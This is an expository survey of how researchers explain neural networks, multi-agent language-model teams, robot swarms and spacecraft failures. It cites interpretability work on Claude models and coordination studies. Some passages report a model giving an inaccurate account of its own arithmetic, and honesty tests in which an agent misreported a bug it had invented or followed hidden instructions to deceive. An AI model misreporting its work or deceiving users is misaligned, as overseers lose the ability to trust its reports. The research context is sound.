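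The more detailed an explanation is, the fewer networks it may apply to. "The network puts numbers on circles" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza. But to predict which sums will fail when a circle is missing, researchers have to check which of the two each network uses.

### Tracing single answers in large language models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published its work on attribution graphs in March 2025. It found that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. This suggests that the model does part of the work in a form that the languages share, although nobody designed it to.

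The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted were successes. One clear success is enough to show that a model can work in a certain way. But for most prompts, the graphs don't adequately explain how the model reaches its answer.

Even a useful graph is incomplete. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on an attempt to reduce the manual work of reading graphs, reports that the selected parts of the graphs for two circuits that recall capital cities averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. Replacement is roughly the share of the influence running from the prompt to the answer that passes through identified features. Completeness is roughly the share of the influences on those features that the graph accounts for. A replacement score of 0.53 means that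 nearly half of the influence on the answer ran through parts that the selection omitted or the substitute got wrong. The Clock and the Pizza are a reason not to assume that this influence is noise.

Asking the model how it reached an answer can be misleading too. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache recall in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that when Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model that had added two numbers, they found that its account of how it did so had little to do with the real process.

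### A workspace that nobody designed

In a later Anthropic project, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something more general than the steps behind one answer. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its hypothesis from global workspace theory. According to this theory of the brain, many specialised processes run separately, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. People can talk about that information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

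A transformer has no separate part for a workspace. At each position in the text, it has a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the final version of the list determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of this list that represents words the model might say. For each layer l, they measured how a small change in the list h⁽ˡ⁾ affects the final list, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

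J⁽ˡ⁾ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h⁽ˡ⁾

The Jacobian lens, as Gurnee and colleagues call it, multiplies h⁽ˡ⁾ by J⁽ˡ⁾ and then applies the model's usual step for turning the final list into word scores. The result ranks the words that the layer's contents tend to make the model output, now or later. The averaging picks out words the model is generally likely to output, rather than effects that occur in only one prompt. The part of the list that the lens picks out accounts for at most 10% of the variation at any layer.

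The researchers chose this part only because the model could put it into words. They then tested whether it also did the other things a workspace should do. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required such an unstated step, swapping directions produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

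A shared workspace should also let many processes use the same information. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

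Other information affects the output without passing through the workspace. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". When they replaced that word with "French" in the workspace, the model identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, the model broke lines at the right length without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

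Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten strongest directions at each position, across a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. The model did much better on mathematical word problems when it wrote out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text and didn't have to be held in the workspace.

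Later layers made one of the most important tests harder to interpret. The researchers used a separate method to estimate the model's representation of an unstated step, such as "China", and split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. Exchanging only the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, although that part accounted for just 10–15% of the variation. Exchanging only the outside part changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials. This could mean that the model also reasons outside the workspace, or later layers might have used the outside part to work out the concept again and put it back into the workspace. When the researchers held the relevant workspace values at their original levels throughout the run, the 28% fell to 6%.

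The same difficulty affects any ablation in a network with many layers. If researchers remove a concept at one layer and a later layer restores it, they may conclude that the model never needed it. Holding the values fixed prevents this only for directions the researchers have already identified, so the concept can still return through others.

### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation is most useful to an engineer if it predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet. The exchanges partly test this, because the researchers calculated the lens from general text and used it on questions chosen for other reasons. In the tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, an exchange was also more likely to work if the concept was more strongly present in the workspace beforehand. But the predictions in these experiments are about what a model does after someone has altered its internal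 values, not what the unaltered model will do.

Gurnee and colleagues predicted that if a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for speech, training what it says when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about honesty and other principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect.

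| Test, with 1 as the most dishonest score | Before training | After training | Before training, with ablation | After training, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that an agent had made up | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training made the model more honest on both tests, as predicted. On the first test, removing the ethical words that had become more active in the workspace after training cut the difference between the trained and untrained models from 0.18 to 0.03, so those words explain almost all of the improvement. On the second test, removing them cut the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three-quarters of that improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from workspace contents that weren't removed.

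Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the workspace when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the current question requires, and bypasses it for routine processing. They acknowledge that they can't yet use this distinction to predict whether an arbitrary task depends on the workspace, so an engineer would have to run the ablation to find out.

Most of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, whose internal values outsiders can't inspect. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *J-Space*, an online explainer, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

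### Built-in and discovered workspaces

Other researchers have built workspaces into networks on purpose. Gurnee and colleagues mention designs that add a narrow shared module through which a network's other parts must communicate. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2025 system by Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen that learns to chain operations by routing information through a workspace.

The designer of such a system knows where the workspace is and which parts can read from it or write to it, so they can disconnect it. But training determines what those parts write to it. A workspace meant for passing on intermediate results might end up carrying something else, or hardly anything, so designers need ablation and patching to check whether the trained system uses it as they intended.

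Even the boundaries of a discovered workspace are uncertain. The Jacobian lens has directions only for single words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a concept that takes several words to express. It also shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the workspace is absent there or the lens can't read it.

Finding a workspace that nobody designed gives some support to the idea that flexible reasoning benefits from a shared place for intermediate results, which is the reason for building workspaces in. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the workspace may be a universal solution that both brains and artificial systems arrive at. Language models learn from text that people wrote, however, so this evidence is less independent than it might seem. It also doesn't show that adding a workspace by hand would help,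 since a separate module might be unnecessary if training produces one anyway. To find out, designers would have to compare networks with and without the module on the same tasks.

It is harder to judge whether the discovery confirms the theory of the brain. In the theory's favour, Gurnee and colleagues selected the directions by a single property, readiness for speech, so the other properties might not have appeared. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, proposed a test of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind by feeding the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the internal values switched sharply to one country or the other.

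Other parts of the theory don't match transformers. In the brain, signals loop back to keep information in the workspace, but in a transformer, information passes through the layers only once for each word. The theory also predicts specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the transformer's workspace directions share their neurons with everything else. Dehaene and Naccache regard the lack of loops as an important difference, though they note that a series of layers, or the model's rereading of its own output, may partly make up for it. They also don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

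The theory also claims that for information to be conscious is simply for it to be in the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache expect some critics to treat the discovery as a refutation, arguing that Claude has a workspace and obviously has no experiences. They reject that argument because they doubt that experience is anything more than this kind of processing. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every result. The experiments do support the theory's account of how information gets used, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that their findings also fit parts of several rival theories.

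## Explaining behaviour in systems built from several modules or agents

In a team of robots or a group of language-model agents, anyone can read each component's instructions and record what it does, so researchers don't have to discover its job first, as they do with a neuron. But the instructions aren't enough to predict what the components will do together, and a group of agents may exchange more messages than anyone has time to read. Researchers therefore look for explanations that don't require following every exchange.

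### Counting robots instead of following them

A macroscopic model ignores individual robots and tracks the share of the group in each state. As an illustration, take a team like the one Steels designed to collect rocks, and suppose that each robot is either searching for samples or busy avoiding something. A searching robot stops at a rate of 0.02 per second, roughly a 2% chance in any given second. A busy robot resumes searching at a rate of 0.06 per second. If s is the share of robots that are searching, then

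ds/dt = 0.06 (1 − s) − 0.02 s

The share of robots searching stops changing when as many robots resume as stop. This happens at s = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, so in a team of 20, an average of 15 robots will be searching. If every robot starts out searching, the equation gives a share of 84% after 12.5 seconds and 77% after 30 seconds.

The model is useful to a designer because it connects the team's behaviour to what the robots do, which indicates what to change. Halving the rate at which robots stop searching, or doubling the rate at which they resume, would raise the share searching to 86%, so the designer can choose whichever is easier. The model only predicts averages, though. In a team of 20, the number of searching robots will often be two above or below 15 by chance.

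The prediction fails if the rates change with the size of the team. Robots have to avoid each other as well as walls, so each extra robot may interrupt the others. Suppose the rate of stopping is 0.001 per second multiplied by the number of robots in the team, which gives 0.02 per second for 20 robots, as before.

| Robots in the team | Rate of stopping | Share searching | Number searching |
|---|---|---|---|
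| 20 | 0.02 | 75% | 15 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 50% | 30 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 23% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6% | 57 |

Fewer than 60 robots will be searching, however many the designer adds. Someone who measured the rates in a team of 20 and assumed they were fixed would expect 150 searchers from a team of 200. Crowding is easy to account for once the designer knows about it, because the rate still depends only on how many robots there are.

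Position is harder to include, as the Game of Life shows. Suppose each cell is alive with probability p, independently of its neighbours. According to the rules, the probability that a cell is alive at the next step is

84 p³ (1 − p)⁶ + 56 p⁴ (1 − p)⁵

This equals p when p is about 0.37, so the model predicts that a random grid with 37% living cells will stay at 37%. The prediction is correct for the first step, when the cells are independent. Afterwards, whether a cell is alive depends on the patterns around it, and simulated grids thin out until about 3% of cells are alive. Although the model uses the correct rules, its predicted density is about twelve times too high because it leaves out where the living cells are.

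Robots that queue at a doorway or gather around the vehicle would cause the same kind of error. A modeller can divide the floor into zones and track the share of robots in each, or record many runs and fit a curve to them. The curve may predict further runs well, but because it isn't derived from the robots' rules, it may not hold in a different building.

### Correcting one module at a time

When the components form a chain, researchers can correct one component's output and see how this affects the final result. This resembles activation patching inside a network, except that people can read what passes between the components. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to a system that wrote captions for photographs. The system is old, but the experiment is still an unusually clear example.

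The system had three components. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image, each with a score. A language model, much simpler than today's, turned the words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then chose the caption that fitted the image best.

The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 images. The workers added and removed words in the detector's output, marked language model captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers removed the marked captions. They fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual and had people rate the new captions.

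| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, words for activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, words for objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all words | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to be the best component to improve, but correcting the reranker helped more. Even a perfect reranker could not always select a good caption, because for 19.2% of the images, most people found none among the ten it had to choose from.

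Correcting a component sometimes made the final caption worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the word, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting activities led to captions such as "A woman holding an office". The later components were suited to the detector's usual mistakes and could do worse when those mistakes were corrected.

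These individual cases are better evidence than the totals. The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is seven images in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The cases also show why errors are hard to attribute to a single module. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed the word with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Correcting any of the three might have prevented the error.

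The method shows how much a designer could gain from a perfect component, but such a component may be impossible to build, so Nushi and colleagues suggest testing partial corrections. The full set of corrections cost them $1,850, far less than it would have cost to develop three better components to find out which one mattered.

With language models, researchers can also replace the model that fills a role. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using teams that answered questions by searching web pages. In some teams, an orchestrator gave tasks to sub-agents and combined their results. Such a team got 34% of the questions right with GPT-5 in every role. Replacing the orchestrator with the weaker GPT-5-nano lowered the score to 21%, and replacing the sub-agents instead lowered it to 19%. Gemini models showed the same pattern, and Kim and colleagues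 suggest that the sub-agents' ability matters more than the orchestrator's.

However, the gap between the two roles is small, and the results for Claude models are unclear because the paper gives two scores for the all-strong team, 43% in one place and 32% in another. A team with a weaker orchestrator scored 42%, so the weaker orchestrator either lowered the team's score by one percentage point or raised it by ten.

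In teams without an orchestrator, the score rose from 50% to 56% when GPT-5-nano replaced one of three GPT-5 agents. If each team answered 100 questions, as in the main experiments, a six-point difference is well within chance, so this is weak evidence of another case where a worse component improves the whole.

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) uses replacement to search for a combination of prompts and models across all the roles, then compares the resulting team with teams that use one model throughout. A designer could get a cheaper team this way without learning why a role needs a strong model. To find out, they would still have to read what the agents passed to one another, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captions.

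### Measuring what the whole adds

Another approach is to ask whether the whole carries information that its parts don't carry separately. For example, suppose a logic gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two inputs together determine the output, but knowing only one is no better than guessing. Researchers call information synergistic when it comes only from the combination of parts.

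Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, turns this into a measure. For a component without randomness, the effective information of an output is

log₂ (number of possible inputs / number of inputs that produce this output)

The gate has four possible inputs, and two of them produce a 1, so an output of 1 has log₂(4/2) = 1 bit of effective information. If we set one input at random, the output provides no information about the other. Excess information is the effective information of the whole minus that of the parts, here 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For a gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the whole has 2 bits for that output and each part has 1, so the excess is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

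Balduzzi applied effective information to gliders in the Game of Life by comparing a three-by-three square of cells containing a glider with squares from 20 steps earlier. Effective information was highest for the earlier square where the glider must have been, and zero for squares too far away or too close to affect the later one.

The distance between the squares also changed how much detail mattered. A three-by-three square has 512 possible states, but at a sufficient distance only five kinds of state made a difference to the later square: the four phases of a glider, and everything else. Balduzzi calls a process emergent if a coarser description expresses it better. This makes the idea that the whole needs its own language more exact, because the terms "glider" and "no glider" come from the calculation, not from an observer.

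The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed a related idea, causal emergence, which compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. It measures how much information the system's present state gives about its next state when an experimenter sets each state in a description equally often. Suppose a robot has three moving states and one docked state. From any moving state it goes to one of the three moving states at random, and once docked it stays docked. The detailed description gives 0.81 bits. Grouping the moving states together gives a coarser description with a higher score, 1 bit, because each of its two states fully determines the next.

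But the way the experimenter sets the states also changed. In the detailed description, the experimenter makes the robot move three times out of four, and in the coarser one only half the time. If the robot moves three times out of four in both, the coarser description also gives 0.81 bits. The whole gain in this example therefore comes from the choice of how to test the robot. The grouping adds no information about what happens next, but it is still a good one because it reduces four states to two without losing any.

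### Synergy in groups of language-model agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

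Agents that all react in the same way can get stuck. If the total is 3 too low and all ten agents add 1, it becomes 7 too high. If all ten then subtract 1, it is 3 too low again. They can succeed only if some change their numbers while others don't, although nobody has assigned these roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In one, agents received only the rules. In another, each also received a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

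One of the measures compares how well the group's current error V predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses X₁ to X₁₀ predict it:

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. A positive S means that the whole provides more information about its own future than the sum of what each part provides separately. The measure can miss synergy because, if all ten agents provide the same information, the sum counts it ten times, which may make S negative.

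After correction for bias, the typical group had a positive score in every condition. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. The result therefore supports a claim about such groups in general, but this test could not identify which groups had synergy.

Telling the agents to think about others changed how they coordinated. After correction for trends and bias, the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had this instruction. The instruction also made the agents differ from each other more consistently. But a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the coordination came mainly from pairs rather than from an irreducible pattern across the group.

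The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy, meaning information that several agents share, predicted success by itself. Groups with more of both did better, which fits the idea that agents need a common aim as well as different roles. Riedl estimated that the instruction slightly improved success by increasing synergy, but this effect fell just short of significance.

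These measures detect coordination more than they explain it. A gate that outputs 1 when its inputs differ and one that outputs 1 when they match both score one bit, even though their outputs are always opposite. Similarly, a synergy score doesn't show which agents hold still or how they come to do so.

Riedl gets closer to an explanation by altering the data and the agents' prompts. Shuffling guesses between agents breaks any pattern that depends on who made them, while shifting each agent's guesses in time keeps its own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. Comparing the scores before and after helps locate the source of the synergy. Because Riedl varied the prompts experimentally, we know that they caused the differences in coordination. The study still doesn't explain how they did so, and a designer who cares about hitting the target would learn more from the success rates.

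### Comparing arrangements of agents

Riedl did not test whether a group does better than one agent. Kim and colleagues did, in the main part of their work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results.
- **Decentralised.** The agents debate with one another and reach a consensus.
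- **Hybrid.** The team has an orchestrator, and its agents can also exchange messages directly.

The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models on six benchmarks, leaving one model out of two benchmarks because it was no longer available. This made 260 configurations. All of them used the same tools and prompts, and teams and single agents had equal reasoning budgets.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with independent team | Change with centralised team |
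|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The changes are relative, so the centralised team's 80.8% gain in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web research, gaining 9.2%, and on office tasks, gaining 5.6%. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team made almost no difference.

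Records of the runs suggest why the results varied so much. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. In financial analysis, different agents could read news, company filings and reports on operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. When the budget is fixed, messages between agents leave less of it for reasoning. A hybrid team took about 44 turns on average, compared with 7 for a single agent.

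The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run, not how many more tasks the teams failed. On average across the benchmarks, single agents failed 53% of the tasks and independent teams failed 63%, only about 1.2 times as many.

### Predicting which arrangement will work

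Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and properties of the arrangement, such as the amount of communication. The equation accounted for 37.3% of the variation in scores on configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler equation using only ability, number of tools and number of agents accounted for 36.0%. The coordination measurements, which were supposed to explain the results, therefore added very little.

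The equation was better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. But those configurations came from benchmarks and models that the researchers had also used to fit the equation. They then tried it on three newer models, using the web research benchmark, and it made the same predictions for all three because they had the same score for general ability.

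| Arrangement | Predicted score | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation always predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but it never did. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team did worse than a single agent. Many of the equation's other predictions were fairly close, so it is somewhat useful as a rough forecast, but a designer with a new model would have done better to test the arrangements.

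The best-known result is a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets about 45% of a task right. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the statistical term for it, which tests whether extra agents help less when the single agent does well, was no longer significant after they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The single agent's score still predicted performance, but that only means that systems generally do better on easier tasks. The office tasks don't fit the rule either, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent that was already getting 63% right.

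*PACE* (2026), a later comparison of teams with other ways of using computation, gives further reasons for caution about such thresholds, including the choice of scale. A rise from 10% to 15% is a relative gain of 50%, while a rise from 80% to 85% is a relative gain of only 6%. Relative gains therefore shrink as the starting score rises, even if a team always adds five points. *PACE* recommends a measure such as the log odds ratio, which is 0.46 for the first gain and 0.35 for the second. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same kind of problem with sudden jumps in ability, where the scoring produced part of the pattern.

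*PACE* also warns that a team may do better simply because it uses more computation. Researchers should give the single agent at least as much computation as the team before attributing a gain to the arrangement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets total computation vary while holding the model, tools, questions and role prompts constant, because the number of debate rounds is part of what distinguishes one arrangement from another. Both designs are reasonable. A designer with a fixed budget needs the comparison at equal computation, while letting computation vary shows what an arrangement does when it runs as intended.

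At equal computation, there is a theoretical argument for the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), about questions that require combining several facts, starts from an agent that has the full context C. If the agents in a team pass on messages M that they derive from C, the messages can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does:

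I(Y ; C) ≥ I(Y ; M)

An ideal single agent could therefore always do at least as well, since it could write the same messages to itself. A real model, however, may overlook facts in a long context and do better with a short summary. The argument also assumes the team has no information beyond C. In the financial tasks, agents found different documents, so their messages could contain information that a single agent with the same budget would not have found.

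Researchers disagree about the best size for a team, partly because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little room to reason, though one weaker model did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications use the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, although total use keeps rising as teams grow. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) separates size from resources by dividing 32 variables among 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents, and varies which agents can take account of each other's variables. It finds that the best kind of group depends on the task.

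Many reported differences may be too small to need an explanation. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared ways of coordinating agents while giving the model equivalent inputs, so any difference should have been noise. In one run, one method beat another by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. When they repeated the comparison with a different random seed, the same method lost by 3 points. They also reviewed ten recent designs and found that seven reported gains smaller than this noise, although they did not rerun those designs in their original settings.

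By this standard, the large effects that Kim and colleagues found look reliable. Averaged over nine models, centralised teams gained 28 points in financial analysis, and every kind of team lost at least 22 points in Minecraft. The differences in software repair look less reliable, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks and most kinds of team came within three points of the single agent.

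## Unexpected failure under each approach

A designer can't tell from an average score how a system will fail, who might notice the fault beforehand, or whether anyone will be able to repair it. All three depend partly on how people built the system. In direct construction, someone writes each component for a stated purpose and can check it against that purpose. This makes the approach look safest, but the system can still fail when every component passes its check.

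### A lander with no broken parts

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it during its descent. Nobody knows the cause for certain, but *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the most likely one.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The flight software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface, and the software probably recorded this as a touchdown. At an altitude of 40 metres, it started using the sensor data and shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

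Engineers already knew about the false signal. Easterbrook (2001) explains in lecture slides on the case that the system requirements included ignoring it, but the software requirements didn't describe it. The software designers therefore didn't understand what they had to guard against. Their program accepted a signal only if it lasted for two time steps, and the false signal probably lasted that long on at least one leg. The engineers who inspected the code didn't understand the effect either.

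This is an interaction failure, in which every component meets its specification but the system still fails. The sensors behaved normally for their type, and the software met its written requirements, which a mathematical proof would have confirmed. Harper warns in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* that formal methods can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the right behaviour.

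Leveson studied four other spacecraft accidents and concluded that in most cases the components had worked as specified. That is true of Ariane 5, a rocket that exploded on its first flight in 1996. Its main guidance computer and the backup received the same unexpected value, and both shut themselves down as their designers had intended. Two of the other accidents fit less well, because in each of them one component was wrong and nobody caught it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric, and a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant.

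Anyone who knew how both the sensors and the program worked could have foreseen the lander's failure. The fix would have been small, since the program only had to discard touchdown signals from before the lander descended to 40 metres.

### How many combinations there are

Finding interaction failures by exhaustive testing would require a designer to test every combination of behaviours. With n behaviours, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and, since each behaviour can be active or inactive, 2ⁿ combinations in total.

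| Behaviours | Pairs | Combinations | Time to try every combination, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |

Testing is more feasible than the last column suggests. If failures come only from pairs of behaviours, few tests are needed, because each test can cover many pairs. For three behaviours A, B and C, four tests are enough: none active, A with B, A with C, and B with C. Together they cover every pair with both active, neither active, and each active without the other. Eight well-chosen tests do the same for twenty behaviours.

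But such tests only vary which behaviours are active. The lander probably failed because a signal generated at about 1,500 metres took effect at 40 metres, so a test would have had to run the whole sequence to catch the fault. Starting conditions also matter, as they did for the wall-follower. Testers therefore have to vary timing and surroundings too, and these can vary without limit however few components the system has.

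Designers can also reduce the number of combinations that matter. If they divide twenty behaviours into four groups of five and ensure that no group can affect another, each group has 32 combinations, for a total of 128 instead of more than a million. This reduction depends on the groups being separate, and Thompson's evolved circuit showed that a wiring diagram may not be enough to establish that.

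### Perrow's normal accidents and Leveson's reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that engineers could always control interactions in this way. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In some systems, he argued, the parts interact in so many ways that nobody can foresee them all. If the system is also tightly coupled, trouble in one part spreads before anyone has time to understand it. Extra safety devices don't solve the problem, because they add more parts and interactions. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable.

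Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complex systems are harder to make safe, but reject Perrow's conclusion. They point out that he put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous class, although no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial aircraft had a very low accident rate. He classed manufacturing as much safer, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, where accidents are common.

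The safety record of nuclear weapons is weak evidence against the view that accidents are inevitable. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many near misses with these weapons, and Leveson and colleagues concede that they could be evidence of either good defences or good luck. An inevitable accident may also take a long time to happen.

Their better argument is that Perrow classified whole industries, while coupling depends on the particular design. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, strictly limited handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled a system was by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

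Some researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations with excellent safety records, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Leveson and colleagues think these researchers made the same mistake. If those systems are loosely coupled, their safety doesn't show that good habits can protect a tightly coupled system.

However, loose coupling is often less efficient, and sometimes it would stop the system from doing its job. The Mars lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds, so nobody on Earth could have checked the decision first.

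The two sides largely agree that redundancy (spare components that take over when others fail) helps little when one cause disables both a component and its spare, as with Ariane 5. Leveson and colleagues would rather remove the hazard or make it much less likely, which may even simplify the system.

Leveson's position is closer to Perrow's than this dispute suggests. In her study of the spacecraft, she writes that people are building software-controlled systems whose interactions nobody can completely plan, understand or guard against. Unlike Perrow, she thinks engineers can usually choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. For a team building a particular system, the disagreement is therefore about whether a looser design could still do the job.

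### A broken robot can hold back the whole swarm

Researchers who design for emergence had reasons to expect fewer failures. A robot swarm has no central computer that can break down, and its members are simple and numerous. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2006) examined whether these features make a swarm robust.

Winfield and Nembrini's robots stay together by radio. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it turns round if too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. The swarm can travel to a beacon and surround it. Winfield and Nembrini listed six kinds of fault, such as a dead radio or a failed motor, and worked out how each would affect five behaviours of the swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

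All the serious failures involved robots that could no longer move but could still communicate. A robot that loses all power is less harmful, because the others treat it as an obstacle and go round it. If only its motors fail, it keeps sending signals, so the others try to stay with it and it holds the group in place.

Winfield and Nembrini also tried a rough formula for the swarm's reliability:

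R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here N is the number of robots, p₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail, and p₆ is the probability that it fails completely. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. For 100 robots, reliability falls to about 0.90. The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that a single immobile robot is fatal to the swarm, whereas their simulations showed that a swarm can sometimes pull free. They still judged the swarm robust and wrote that this level of fault tolerance "comes for free".

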